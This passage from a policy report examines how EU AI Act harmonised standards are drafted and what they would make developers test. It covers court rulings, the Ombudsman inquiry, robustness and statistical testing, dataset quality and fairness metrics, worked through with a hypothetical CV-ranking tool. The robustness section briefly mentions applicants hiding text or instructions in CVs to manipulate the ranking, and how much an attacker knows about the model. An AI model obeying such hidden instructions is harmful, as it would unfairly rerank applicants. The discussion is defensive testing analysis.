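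The Commission also points to checks on the committee's work: the public enquiry, its own power to refuse citation, and formal objections from the European Parliament or a member state. But the Commission itself rules on those objections, so after citation it would be judging a standard it had already approved. A union or a rejected applicant cannot lodge an objection and would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to lodge one.

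The Commission describes limits on its own powers that make its review harder to rely on for decisions like the choice of a bias test. It says it may not interfere with a standard's technical content, so it has little ground to overrule the committee if the choice is technical. If the choice is a legal interpretation, the committee should not have made it, because the Commission's checklist instructs standards bodies not to interpret the law. A standard could avoid this problem by letting each developer choose and justify a measure, much as the risk-management draft does for acceptable risk. But a single company with a direct interest in the answer would then make the decision, which is worse by the critics' own criteria.

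None of this shows that JTC 21 will choose badly. Legislators could have picked a measure themselves but didn't, and someone has to pick one before anyone can test a hiring tool. The critics' case is strongest where a standard sets a level or definition that determines who bears the errors, and much weaker for clauses on things like log formats.

### What the Court of Justice has decided

The EU's Court of Justice has ruled on the legal status of harmonised standards in two main cases. *James Elliott* (2016) began after a youth centre in Dublin cracked and the contractor, James Elliott Construction, sued the supplier of the crushed stone used under it. A harmonised standard covered that kind of stone, but a private organisation had written it, so the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether the EU court had the power to interpret it.

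The Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard "forms part of EU law" once the Commission has published its reference, partly because following the standard brings a presumption of conformity. The Court also relied on the Commission's control over the process, which includes requesting the standard and subjecting the drafting to "detailed monitoring". If an authority and the ranking firm disagreed in court about a clause of EN 18286, the judges could now ask the Court what the clause means. The ruling concerned interpretation and did not settle whether a court can strike down a clause for breaching fundamental rights.

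After the ruling, the Commission revised the template for its requests to standards bodies and wrote guidance for the officials who check standards. It also moved citations into the part of the Official Journal that contains legislation.

The 2024 ruling, *Public.Resource.Org*, followed from the first. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts legal texts online, and the Irish group Right to Know had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies. In March 2024 the Court ruled that an overriding public interest required disclosure, because the standards were part of the law and the rule of law requires that people have free access to it.

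Getting the text of a standard can still take time. In May 2024, less than three months after the judgment, a group of applicants asked the Commission for a list of other standards. In November their lawyer had to ask it to reconsider, as the European Commission's *Your confirmatory application for access to documents under Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (2025) records.

The Commission applies the 2024 ruling to a standard only from the day it is cited, when it gains legal effect. Of the AI standards, only EN 18286 has been cited. The Commission believes it must refuse to release drafts, minutes, agendas and experts' contributions because publication would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, and it sees no overriding public interest in releasing them.

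The Court has not confirmed that reading. European Ombudsman Anjinho noted in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), that the judges took no position on minutes, agendas or lists of participants. The Commission's view is defensible, since a draft binds nobody. But it gives the public a right to the text only after the committee has made its choices, and the text does not show who argued for them. The public enquiry partly compensates for this by letting people see a draft while it can still change.

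### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July 2025. It argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the Commission must therefore make sure the people writing them work openly and represent a fair balance of interests. Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September with thirteen questions. She also asked to inspect documents, including a list of JTC 21's members and their affiliations.

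One of her concerns was that the Commission had told the campaigners it was not responsible for the content that standards bodies produce "or the way in which they produce it". She found that hard to reconcile with the case law. In its February 2026 reply, the Commission accepted that it has a "central role" before, during and after the drafting, and a duty to monitor the work in detail.

By the end of April, Anjinho considered that the Commission had clarified how it monitored JTC 21 and what it did to include more groups. She was not satisfied on transparency, so she asked for a meeting by mid-June to find out whether the Commission had any legal means to require more transparency from the standards bodies.

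The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. The summary of her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), credits the Commission with taking concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and working to increase civil society's participation. But she stressed that transparency matters in any procedure that produces measures with a key role in implementing EU law. She encouraged the Commission to use its existing powers to make the standards bodies more transparent, and suggested ways to do so. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

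The decision gives the Commission an independent finding that its supervision was adequate, and it gives the campaigners official backing for their demand for openness. It does not establish that JTC 21 is balanced, because the Ombudsman investigates EU institutions and could judge only how the Commission dealt with CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations. She also cannot compel the Commission to follow her suggestions.

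The Commission has some means of acting on them. Its 2025 request already obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have involved small firms and civil society. It also helps to fund them. The law may also change, since the Commission has proposed a new standardisation regulation to replace the 2012 one (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*).

A quicker opportunity comes in February 2027, when the current request expires, probably with most of the AI standards unfinished. The Commission could agree to extend it only if JTC 21 publishes how many experts each type of organisation sends and who pays the consultants. CEN and CENELEC could refuse, but the Commission would then have to find someone else to write the standards.

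## What would a robustness standard make a developer test?

Whoever finishes the robustness standard for the AI Act will have to turn a few general phrases into tests a firm can run. Robustness is how far a system keeps performing as intended when its inputs or conditions change, by accident or on purpose. The firm that ranks applicants can expect both kinds of change, since some applicants will send a crooked scan of a paper CV and a few may hide text in the file to move themselves up the list.

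### What the law and the Commission ask for

Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life (European Commission, *Article 15*). Developers must declare the accuracy level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use.

The paragraph on robustness requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, especially those from contact with people or other systems. Backups and fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this. If a system keeps learning after release, its developer must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence what the system does next. A separate paragraph on attacks covers poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

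Unlike "appropriate", "as resilient as possible" sets no obvious limit, because a firm can nearly always make its tool slightly more resilient by spending more. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in these provisions, which they say researchers had largely neglected.

Accidents and attacks can also be hard to tell apart. A bad scan is a robustness problem, and hidden text is a cybersecurity problem. An applicant who copies every keyword from the job advertisement is harder to classify, and if the two standards are separate, neither might cover that case. In its 2025 request, the European Commission therefore tells CEN and CENELEC to keep the standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity coherent.

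The request goes into most detail on accuracy, which it defines as a system's ability to perform the task it was designed for. It warns against confusing this with "statistical accuracy", the share of correct answers. If 10 of 400 applicants are suitable, a tool that rejects everyone is right 97.5% of the time but finds no suitable applicants. The standard must require developers to select, declare, measure and validate their metrics. Where justified, it should also provide metrics for particular kinds of system, with "suitably defined levels" to measure against.

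On robustness, the request requires only that the standard cover every element of the relevant paragraph. The cybersecurity instruction is similar, but also requires the standard to take account of the EU's security requirements for digital products.

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) points to a second mechanism in Article 15, besides standards. The Commission must encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which could give developers common test tasks that a general standard lacks.

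### What the drafts contain

JTC 21 first planned to cover accuracy and robustness in a single document, prEN 18229-2. ISS, the Serbian standards body, still described it that way in May 2026, but the committee appears to have split it since. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed prEN 18229-2 as a transparency standard. According to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* page, work on separate standards for accuracy (prEN 18229-4) and robustness (prEN 18229-5) began on 4 August 2026.

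According to its summary, the accuracy part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* contains requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to name a metric for ranking job applicants. More specialised standards are under way, including a European one on computer vision and an international one, ISO/IEC 4213, on measuring the performance of classification and recommendation systems. ISO/IEC 4213 is probably the closest match for the ranking firm.

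The main published international texts on robustness are the ISO/IEC 24029 series, which covers neural networks. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023* (2023) gives background on existing ways to assess robustness and, as a technical report, imposes no requirements on developers. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2* explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods, which prove that a network has a given property. Neither document's scope mentions a minimum level of robustness, and neither would cover a ranking tool built from decision trees, because such a tool is not a neural network.

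The cybersecurity draft that CEN sent out for comment in May 2026 gives a better idea of what a European testing standard may look like. Under the draft, the developer describes how and where the system will operate, identifies its vulnerabilities and the threats to it, decides which risks matter, and chooses measures against them. For each type of attack in Article 15, the draft has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to and resolving the attack, and on limiting its effects.

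The draft's next clauses, on testing, cover resistance to poisoned data, adversarial inputs, leaks of confidential information, and red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. One clause concerns how much the tester assumes an attacker knows, which can determine the result. An attacker who sees only the finished list has to guess which words would raise a score most, while one with a copy of the ranking model can calculate them. A tool that withstands the first attacker might therefore fail against the second.

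The draft's scope refers to "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal, and one of the testing clauses covers acceptance criteria. But if a technique isn't reasonably attainable for a system, the introduction allows the developer to use something else and justify the choice in its technical documentation.

The quality management standard, EN 18286, also has general rules on testing. CEN's October 2025 draft required a written test plan that suits the system's intended purpose and covers foreseeable misuse. The plan had to describe the test conditions so that someone else could repeat the tests. The developer also had to choose "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results and include them in the plan.

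### Choosing the conditions and the metric

Before testing anything, the ranking firm has to write down the conditions in which its tool should work. These might include the languages and file types it accepts, the kinds of job it covers and the usual number of applicants. The firm can then choose changes that test those conditions:

- noise, such as typing errors and badly scanned pages
- changed data, such as new job titles or qualifications from another country
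- deliberate attack, such as hidden text

*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that robustness standards should set clear requirements for how developers select these changes, along with the tests, metrics and thresholds. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, also expects standards to define the conditions under which a developer measures robustness.

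The choice of metric can hide a failure. Suppose the tool puts 80% of suitable candidates in its top 20 when they send an ordinary file, but only 40% when they send a scan. If 5% of suitable candidates send scans, the overall figure is 78%, only slightly below the result for ordinary files. A standard could prevent this by requiring a separate result for each condition, or by judging the tool by its worst result.

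### Statistical, formal and empirical methods

A statistical method measures how often a system fails on a sample to estimate its failure rate in use. A formal method proves that no input within a defined set causes a failure. An empirical method looks for failures by trying inputs, often ones the tester expects to cause trouble.

A simple ranking tool shows how a formal proof works. The tool adds 0.8 points to a candidate's score for each year of experience. If the recorded experience is wrong by at most half a year, the score is wrong by at most 0.4 points. A candidate who leads by 0.5 points therefore keeps the lead, whatever the exact error. For a neural network, software has to calculate such limits layer by layer. In large networks, the limits often become too loose to prove anything useful, or the calculation takes too long.

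ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI* (2024) covers several empirical techniques. In metamorphic testing, the tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. For example, moving the education section of a CV below the work history shouldn't change the score the CV receives. In differential testing, the tester gives the same inputs to two systems and investigates where they disagree. Coverage-guided fuzzing generates many altered inputs automatically and keeps those that exercise new parts of the software.

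A tester who finds no failures may have looked in the wrong places. Published defences often fail when testers adapt their attacks to them. A standard with a fixed list of attacks would therefore become a weaker test as soon as developers built their defences around the list.

The Joint Research Centre suggests a way to limit this problem in cybersecurity. In its brief, it expects security goals to apply mainly to the whole system, since fixes to the model itself may not be fully effective. For instance, the ranking firm could delete invisible text from a CV before passing it to the model, and the standard could require a test of whether hidden instructions still change the final list.

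### 3,000 altered applications and no failures

Suppose the ranking firm takes 3,000 applications and makes one realistic change to each, such as adding a typing error or using a different file format. It counts a failure whenever the change moves a candidate more than 20 places in a list of 400, and it finds none.

The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for f gives the highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence:

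f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 3,000 tests produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%, or 1,000 failures per million applications. One failure would raise the bound to about 0.16%. To reduce it to 10 per million, the firm would need 300,000 tests without a failure.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the applications the tool will receive. If the firm had altered 100 applications in 30 ways each, the 30 results for each application would tend to be similar. In the worst case, the 3,000 tests would be equivalent to only 100 independent ones, and the bound would be 3%.

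A bound on the failure rate across all applicants doesn't necessarily hold for each group. If only 60 of the 3,000 applications came from people over 60, the failure rate for that group could be as high as 5%. The result also doesn't cover alterations the firm left out, or applicants who deliberately search for a weakness.

The definition of failure matters just as much. A candidate who falls from 5th to 24th place has moved only 19 places, so the firm doesn't count it as a failure. But a recruiter who reads only the top 10 won't see that application.

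If the firm finds failures, it will presumably repair the tool. It then needs new applications for the next test, because the repair may work only for the cases that prompted it.

### A guarantee within a radius

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee about a single input. It suits inputs made of numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph, so it is more useful for face recognition than for CVs. The method has three steps:

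1. Software makes many copies of the photograph and adds random noise to every pixel value. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. The model classifies each copy, and the system returns the most common answer.
3. The developer estimates p, the probability that a noisy copy receives that answer, and calculates the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. For p = 0.9, it is 1.28. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, so a change to the photograph smaller than 0.64 cannot alter the system's answer. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

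A radius of 0.64 allows only a small change to an image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker could reach the limit by changing one value by 0.64. An attacker who changed all the values equally in a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has about 150,000 values, could change each by less than 0.002. This is under half of one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also hides details the model needs, so p tends to fall. At p = 0.5 the radius is zero. The developer must also use a cautious estimate of p, because it can test only a limited number of copies. Even if 3,000 copies all received the same answer, the 3/n rule would support only p = 0.999 at 95% confidence, which gives a radius of about 1.5.

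The guarantee is that the system's answer is stable, not that it is correct, so smoothing can certify a match to the wrong person. It applies only to the photograph the developer tested, and only if the system in use adds noise and takes a vote in the same way, which can mean running the model thousands of times for one decision.

Turning a photograph by a few degrees can change far more pixel values than the radius allows, even though a person would barely notice. Replacing "nurse" with "registered nurse" in a CV has no natural size in pixel-like units. The ranking firm would need a method designed for text or have to rely on statistical and empirical tests.

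### From test scores to real use

A robustness score predicts behaviour in use only as far as the test resembles that use. In image classifiers, resistance to artificial noise has often predicted poorly how well a model handles photographs from a new source. Similarly, once many applicants write their CVs with a chatbot, the CVs may become so alike that a hiring tool tested on older ones can no longer tell the candidates apart.

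*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches Article 15 to methods that address some of these problems. They include stress tests with extreme loads and unusual cases, and drift detection, which looks for changes in the incoming data. Another is chaos engineering, in which engineers deliberately break part of a system under realistic conditions. The ranking firm could switch off the component that reads PDF files, then check that the tool passes the application to a recruiter instead of scoring a blank page and ranking the candidate last.

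The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 would require monitoring from release until the system is no longer in use. The developer would have to track whether its safeguards work, using indicators and feedback that includes the views of affected people. If the developer can't monitor the system, it would have to tell its customers what to monitor where this is necessary to reduce risk.

A hiring tool's most important errors are also the hardest to see. An employer can observe how the people it hired perform, but it learns nothing about a suitable candidate whom the tool ranked 350th. This can get worse if recruiters read only the top of the list and the tool learns from their choices, because its early mistakes can then reinforce themselves. Employers could have recruiters read a random sample of low-ranked applications. If they found no suitable candidate among 300, the employer could be 95% confident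 that at most about 1% of low-ranked applicants were suitable. This is much better evidence than complaints, because rejected candidates rarely know why they were rejected.

### Who sets the pass mark?

A standard can specify the test procedure, the metric or the pass mark, and each choice leaves the developer a different amount of freedom. The clauses below are hypothetical.

| What the standard fixes | Possible clause for a ranking tool | What the firm still decides |
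|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Test the tool on altered applications and record the results | Which alterations to make, what counts as a failure and how many failures to accept |
| Metric | Report the share of altered applications that move more than 20 places | How large that share may be |
| Pass mark | Show with 95% confidence that the share is at most 0.1% | Whether to aim for something stricter |

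The European texts mostly don't set pass marks. The quality-management draft requires developers to set numerical limits, and the risk-management draft leaves them to set criteria for acceptable risk. The accuracy and robustness standards could still include pass marks, but the Joint Research Centre doubts that standards can prescribe metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. In its brief, the Centre instead expects general requirements that make developers show why their chosen metrics and thresholds are appropriate.

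The main reason to leave the number open is that uses differ. A tool that removes the weakest tenth of applicants can tolerate more movement in the middle of the list than one that picks three people for interview. A single limit could be too loose for medical devices and impossible for a hiring tool to meet. It could also become outdated as models improve, and changing it would take another round of drafting and comment. Critics already consider such choices too political for a standards body.

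But a developer can comply by setting a weak target. Suppose the ranking firm allows a failure rate of 5% and finds 120 failures in 3,000 tests. Its failure rate is 4%, and the upper bound is about 4.6%, so it meets its limit. A competitor sets its limit at 0.1% and finds one failure in 3,000 tests. Its upper bound is 0.16%, so it fails its own test. If the standard fixes only the procedure and the metric, only the tool with 120 failures complies.

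The AI Act offers some protection by requiring developers to set their thresholds before the test. A firm could still run trials first and choose a threshold it knows it can meet. An authority that objected would have to argue that 5% is not an "appropriate level".

*Governance-as-Code* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the developer declares and justifies a target, but the target cannot fall below a floor:

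required level = max(floor, claimed level − tolerated drop)

The claimed level comes from the developer's technical documentation. Suppose the developer claims that 95% of altered applications keep roughly the same place, and the floor is 90%. If the developer tolerates a drop of 3 points, the tool must reach 92%. If it tolerates a drop of 10 points, the tool must reach 90%, because the formula would otherwise give 85%, which is below the floor.

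The formula makes a developer's choices visible and easy to check. But the developer sets both the claim and the tolerated drop, so only the floor prevents a weak target. The proposal would take that floor from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. It cites HELM, a language-model benchmark that would be of little use for testing a system that ranks job applicants. Someone would still have to choose the floor for each use.

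A common minimum requirement is easiest to defend where many systems do the same narrow task. The Commission's request allows specifications for particular uses in biometrics, and a committee could, for example, set a maximum error rate for matching faces in poor light. Tools that rank job applications vary more because each employer is looking for something different. For these tools, a standard could fix the metric, a minimum set of alterations and the number of tests, and require developers to give customers both the target and the result. Employers could then see that one tool's target allows 5% of altered applications to fail, while another's allows only 0.1%.

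## What would a data standard make a developer do?

The ranking firm's robustness results are only as reliable as the applications it tests with, and the tool's scores depend on the past applications it learned from. Article 10 of the AI Act sets rules for both kinds of data. It covers training data, from which a model learns; validation data, which the developer uses to tune and compare versions; and test data, which the developer sets aside to measure the finished system. If a system involves no training, for example because engineers wrote its scoring rules by hand, the article applies only to the test data.

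### What Article 10 requires

The amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires datasets to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and error-free. What each requirement means depends on the intended purpose.

Relevance means the data bear on the task. If the firm trained its tool on 20,000 applications for software jobs, a hospital should not rely on it to hire nurses, because those applications contain little information about what makes a good nurse. Datasets must also reflect the setting where customers will use the system, including its geography. A tool for Spanish employers needs examples of Spanish qualifications.

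Representativeness concerns the people on whom employers will use the tool. For the ranking firm, these are its customers' applicants, who may differ a good deal from the general population. Suppose 10% of those applicants are over 55, but only 4% of the 20,000 training applications come from that age group. That share is too low, but it still amounts to 800 people. A test set of 500 applications with the right share would contain only 50. If the tool selected 80% of the older candidates it should select, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points with 800 such candidates and 11 with 50. A standard therefore has to address the number of people in each group as well as the group's share of the data.

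Data can also match the applicants and still be skewed if something else has already influenced who applies. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes two rulings on how Facebook's algorithm delivers job adverts. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found it discriminatory in February 2025, and France's equality regulator reached the same conclusion that October. If few women see an advert, even a perfect sample of the people who answered it will contain few women.

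The phrase "to the best extent possible" softens the duties on errors and completeness. The Commission's 2021 proposal lacked it, and no large dataset could have met that version. In 2021, researchers checked ten widely used test sets and estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The final wording makes the duties achievable but doesn't specify how much checking is enough.

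Article 10 also requires developers to follow practices that cover design choices, the origin of the data, preparation steps such as labelling, and gaps that prevent compliance. They must examine the data for harmful or discriminatory bias and take measures against it. They must also state their assumptions about what the data measure. If the ranking firm labels a past applicant "suitable" because a recruiter invited that person to interview, it is assuming that recruiters invited the right people.

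The employer, as deployer, also has a smaller duty. Article 26 of the Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, requires deployers to ensure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. An employer who feeds two-line online forms into a tool built for full CVs might breach this duty even if the developer's datasets are flawless.

### From raw applications to a documented dataset

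The main international texts are the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality for analytics and machine learning. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-1* (2025) describes Part 1 as a guide to how the documents fit together. Part 2 provides quality measures. Part 3 sets requirements for managing and continually improving data quality, according to CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3* (2025). Part 4 covers common approaches, including for labelling, that organisations of any type or size can use, according to CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4* (2025). In early 2025, CEN consulted its members on adopting Parts 1, 3 and 4.

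A European technical report adapts some of this material. According to iTeh Standards' *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context*, the report takes quality measures from ISO/IEC 5259-2 and other models and sets checkpoints for a dataset from collection to reuse. Because it is a technical report, following it gives developers no presumption of conformity.

That job falls to prEN 18284, the draft standard on datasets. StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI* says that it defines metrics and methods for assessing representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. The convenor of the working group outlined a June 2025 version in a talk: Davenport (2025), in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, listed chapters on planning, raw data, labels, release, maintenance and use. For the ranking firm, work along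 these lines might go as follows:

1. **Record the origin.** The firm notes who supplied each application, when, and for what purpose the applicant originally gave the data. Most people applied to get a job and did not expect to train a model, so the firm also has to check that data protection law allows the new use.
2. **Measure quality.** It counts missing work histories and duplicates, and compares the languages, ages and occupations in the data with those of its customers' applicants.
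3. **Check the labels.** A second recruiter assesses 400 applications without seeing the first recruiter's decision. If the two disagree on 48, or 12%, either the labels contain mistakes or the instructions are unclear. If they disagree on 8% of younger applicants and 20% of older ones, the labels are less reliable for the older group.
4. **Find the gaps.** Perhaps the data contain almost nobody returning from a career break. The firm can collect more applications, or tell employers not to use the tool for such candidates.
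5. **Correct and document.** It fixes what it can, repeats the measurements, and keeps a record of each change and of the problems that remain.
6. **Separate the test data.** Someone who applied for three jobs with nearly the same CV could end up in both the training and the test data. The tool might then score well by recognising that CV. The firm can avoid this by splitting the data by person instead of by application.

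The last step corresponds to the "semantic independence" of test data, a topic in Davenport's outline. The outline also refers readers to the cybersecurity standard for poisoned data and to the bias standard for removing bias, so a developer could not meet Article 10 with the dataset standard alone.

Carefully documenting data quality does not guarantee that the data is lawful. The firm's dataset of recruiters' past decisions could be clean, complete and consistently labelled even if those decisions were prejudiced. That prejudice is mainly a matter for the bias standard.

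### One tool, two fairness tests

Public comment on that document, the bias draft prEN 18283, opened in October, Napolitano reports. JTC 21 reviewed it and the dataset draft at a three-day workshop in Delft in January 2026 and hoped to send both to the Commission by mid-June, according to ETUC. A hypothetical case shows what the committee has to decide.

A large employer receives 10,000 applications through the ranking tool, 8,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B. The tool selects 80% of the qualified people in each group and nobody else.

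| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Qualified | 2,000 (25%) | 350 (17.5%) |
| Selected | 1,600 | 280 |
| Share of qualified applicants selected | 80% | 80% |
| Share of all applicants selected | 20% | 14% |

A qualified person has the same chance in either group. But group B's selection rate is only 0.70 times group A's (14 divided by 20). The tool therefore fails the "four-fifths rule" in American federal guidelines from 1978, under which a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The rule is a rough screen, and an employer can still defend the result by showing that the selection criteria relate to the job.

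The two tests conflict because the groups differ in the share of qualified applicants. If q is that share, t the chance that the tool selects a qualified applicant, and f the chance that it selects an unqualified one, then:

selection rate = q × t + (1 − q) × f

In the example f is zero and t is the same for both groups, so the ratio of the selection rates equals the ratio of the qualified shares: 17.5 / 25 = 0.70. Making the tool better at finding qualified people in both groups would raise both rates but leave the ratio unchanged. More generally, if t and f are the same for both groups, the gap between their selection rates is:

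(q of group A − q of group B) × (t − f)

The gap disappears only if the groups are equally qualified or if the tool is no better than picking at random (t equals f).

The firm could pass the four-fifths rule by treating qualified people differently by group. It would have to move 34 of its 1,880 places from group A to group B. It would then select 1,566 people from A and 314 from B, and the ratio of selection rates would be just above 0.80. A qualified person would have a 78% chance of selection in group A and a 90% chance in group B.

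It could also make the tool worse. If the tool kept selecting 80% of the qualified applicants but also picked about 9% of the unqualified ones in each group, the ratio would reach 0.80. The tool would pass both tests, since equally qualified people would have the same chance whatever their group, but the employer would have to interview some 680 people who could not do the job. A bias measure therefore needs to be paired with an accuracy measure.

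### Who should choose the measure?

One argument for comparing selection rates is that a firm's labels of who is "qualified" may be wrong. Suppose group B really has 500 qualified applicants, but past recruiters overlooked 150 of them and the firm's labels repeat the mistake. The tool would then select 280 of the 500, or 56%, but the firm would report 80% because it would count only the 350 labeled qualified. Selection rates don't depend on those labels. They are also easy for an outsider to calculate, which helps explain why New York City's bias-audit law uses them.

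The argument for comparing qualified applicants is that equal selection rates can require the firm to treat equally qualified people differently because of their group, which EU discrimination law allows only within narrow limits. EU law also has no general four-fifths threshold, and employers can sometimes justify a gap in selection rates. A standard that set one number for all cases could therefore pass unlawful tools and fail lawful ones.

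If the standard leaves the choice to the developer, the firm can run both tests on its data and report the one it passes. If the standard requires one test, that test may be unsuitable for some uses. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, describe the risk that a standard will be either too vague to guide developers or too prescriptive for the variety of AI systems. They add that experts are far from agreeing on how to detect and reduce bias. They also doubt, as consumer organisations do, that standards bodies have the legitimacy to decide.

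Existing texts don't resolve the matter. A technical report from ISO/IEC (2021) describes ways to measure bias in AI-aided decisions, and a later specification from ISO/IEC (2024) covers how to treat unwanted bias in classification and regression. Davis and Schmidt think the available documents avoid directly addressing what bias is. The European committee also had trouble. Davenport's slides show that in June 2025 the outline of its bias draft included a clause on measures of bias marked "help welcomed".

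The draft's scope suggests that developers will keep much of the choice. According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias*, the scope includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". A firm that specified equal chances for qualified applicants would find no unwanted bias in the example, while one that specified equal selection rates would. But the summary adds "in the context of the AI Act", and Article 10 of the Act defines the biases to look for by their likely harm or unlawfulness, regardless of the developer's intent, so an authority could object to a convenient specification. The Commission will have to check that the finished text doesn't narrow the legal duty to the biases a company wants to remove.

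For hiring tools, the committee could reasonably require developers to report both measures for every group large enough to test, and to explain any gap. This would stop a firm from hiding the less flattering figure and give employers and courts the numbers they need to judge the case, though it would not specify which gaps are acceptable.

### Using sensitive data to look for bias

Either calculation requires the firm to know who belongs to which group. Leaving ethnic origin out of the data doesn't prevent bias, because a postcode or a language can act as a proxy for it. The European Commission's first request for standards, in 2023, mentioned proxy discrimination, as Davis and Schmidt note. Its 2025 request replaced that passage with a general instruction to cover every element of Article 10.

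EU data protection law normally prohibits the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Age and sex are not on the list, so the firm can test for bias on those grounds under the ordinary rules. It needs an exception to use data in the special categories. The AI Act originally had one for developers of high-risk systems in Article 10(5), which the July 2026 amendment moved to a new Article 4a.

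*Article 4a* lets developers of high-risk systems use such data where this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. They must also meet six conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job
- technical limits prevent reuse, and the developer applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes)
- only authorised people have access, and the developer documents that access
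- no other party receives or sees the data
- the developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first
- its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked

Showing that the first condition is met takes some work. The ranking firm could create pairs of artificial CVs that differ only in the name, and see whether a name associated with an ethnic minority lowers the score. If this test reveals the problem, the firm doesn't need real people's data. But the test wouldn't show whether the tool marks down foreign diplomas, since both CVs in a pair would list the same diploma. To find that effect, the firm would probably need the ethnic origin of real applicants, which CVs rarely state. It could ask applicants to volunteer the information, but those who answer may differ from those who don't.

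Two other conditions make checking harder. The ban on access by other parties protects applicants, but it could prevent an independent auditor from repeating the test on the original data. The firm must also delete the data, so if an authority questions the result two years later, the firm may have only its calculations to show. A standard could help by specifying which summary figures to keep, such as the number of people and the selection rate in each group.

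JTC 21 was not working on such rules in June 2025, when the conditions were still in Article 10. Davenport said this was because the provision is a conditional permission, not a requirement, and because the committee lacked earlier standards and specific knowledge to draw on. He also asked how anyone would standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary". The question is fair, but without a standard, small developers have to interpret the riskiest part of the process alone.

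The 2026 amendment also extended the permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to developers and deployers of other AI systems and models. They may now use sensitive data to look for harmful or discriminatory bias if they meet the same conditions. An employer could test the ranking tool for bias on its own applicants, for example. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists this extension among the main changes. The new paragraph explicitly creates no duty to run such tests.

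Recital 70 justifies the exception as a protection against discrimination from biased AI. But companies could collect sensitive data in the name of fairness and then lose or misuse them. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities raised similar concerns in January 2026, recommending that such data be used only where strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards. The final text kept the words "strictly necessary" for both groups of users.

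### When the training data are most of the web

These duties suit the ranking firm's 20,000 applications, which it can trace, sample and relabel, but they fit general-purpose models poorly. The developer of a large language model trains it on trillions of words, mostly scraped from websites, and often cannot tell who wrote a passage or whether the author gave permission. Sampling can show what the data look like on average but will probably miss rare material that still affects the model. No one can say whether the text is "sufficiently representative" either, because the model has no single purpose or group of users to compare it with.

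Article 10 therefore matters for a general-purpose model only when someone builds it into a high-risk system. Suppose the ranking firm replaces its own model with a commercial language model and trains it further on the 20,000 applications. On a literal reading of Article 10, the training data now include the web text used to train the commercial model, which the firm has never seen. A more practical reading would focus on the data the firm adds and on tests of the finished tool, but no court has confirmed that reading.

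Under Article 25, the supplier of a model or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing what information, technical access and other assistance it will give the developer to help it comply, according to Osborne Clarke's text. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. A firm of 30 people can hardly dictate terms to a large AI company, so much may depend on the voluntary contract terms that the Commission's AI Office may draw up.

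Instead of meeting Article 10, developers of general-purpose models must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. This duty comes from Article 53 and has applied to new models since August 2025. Developers of older models have until August 2027. In July 2025 the Commission issued a template with three parts:

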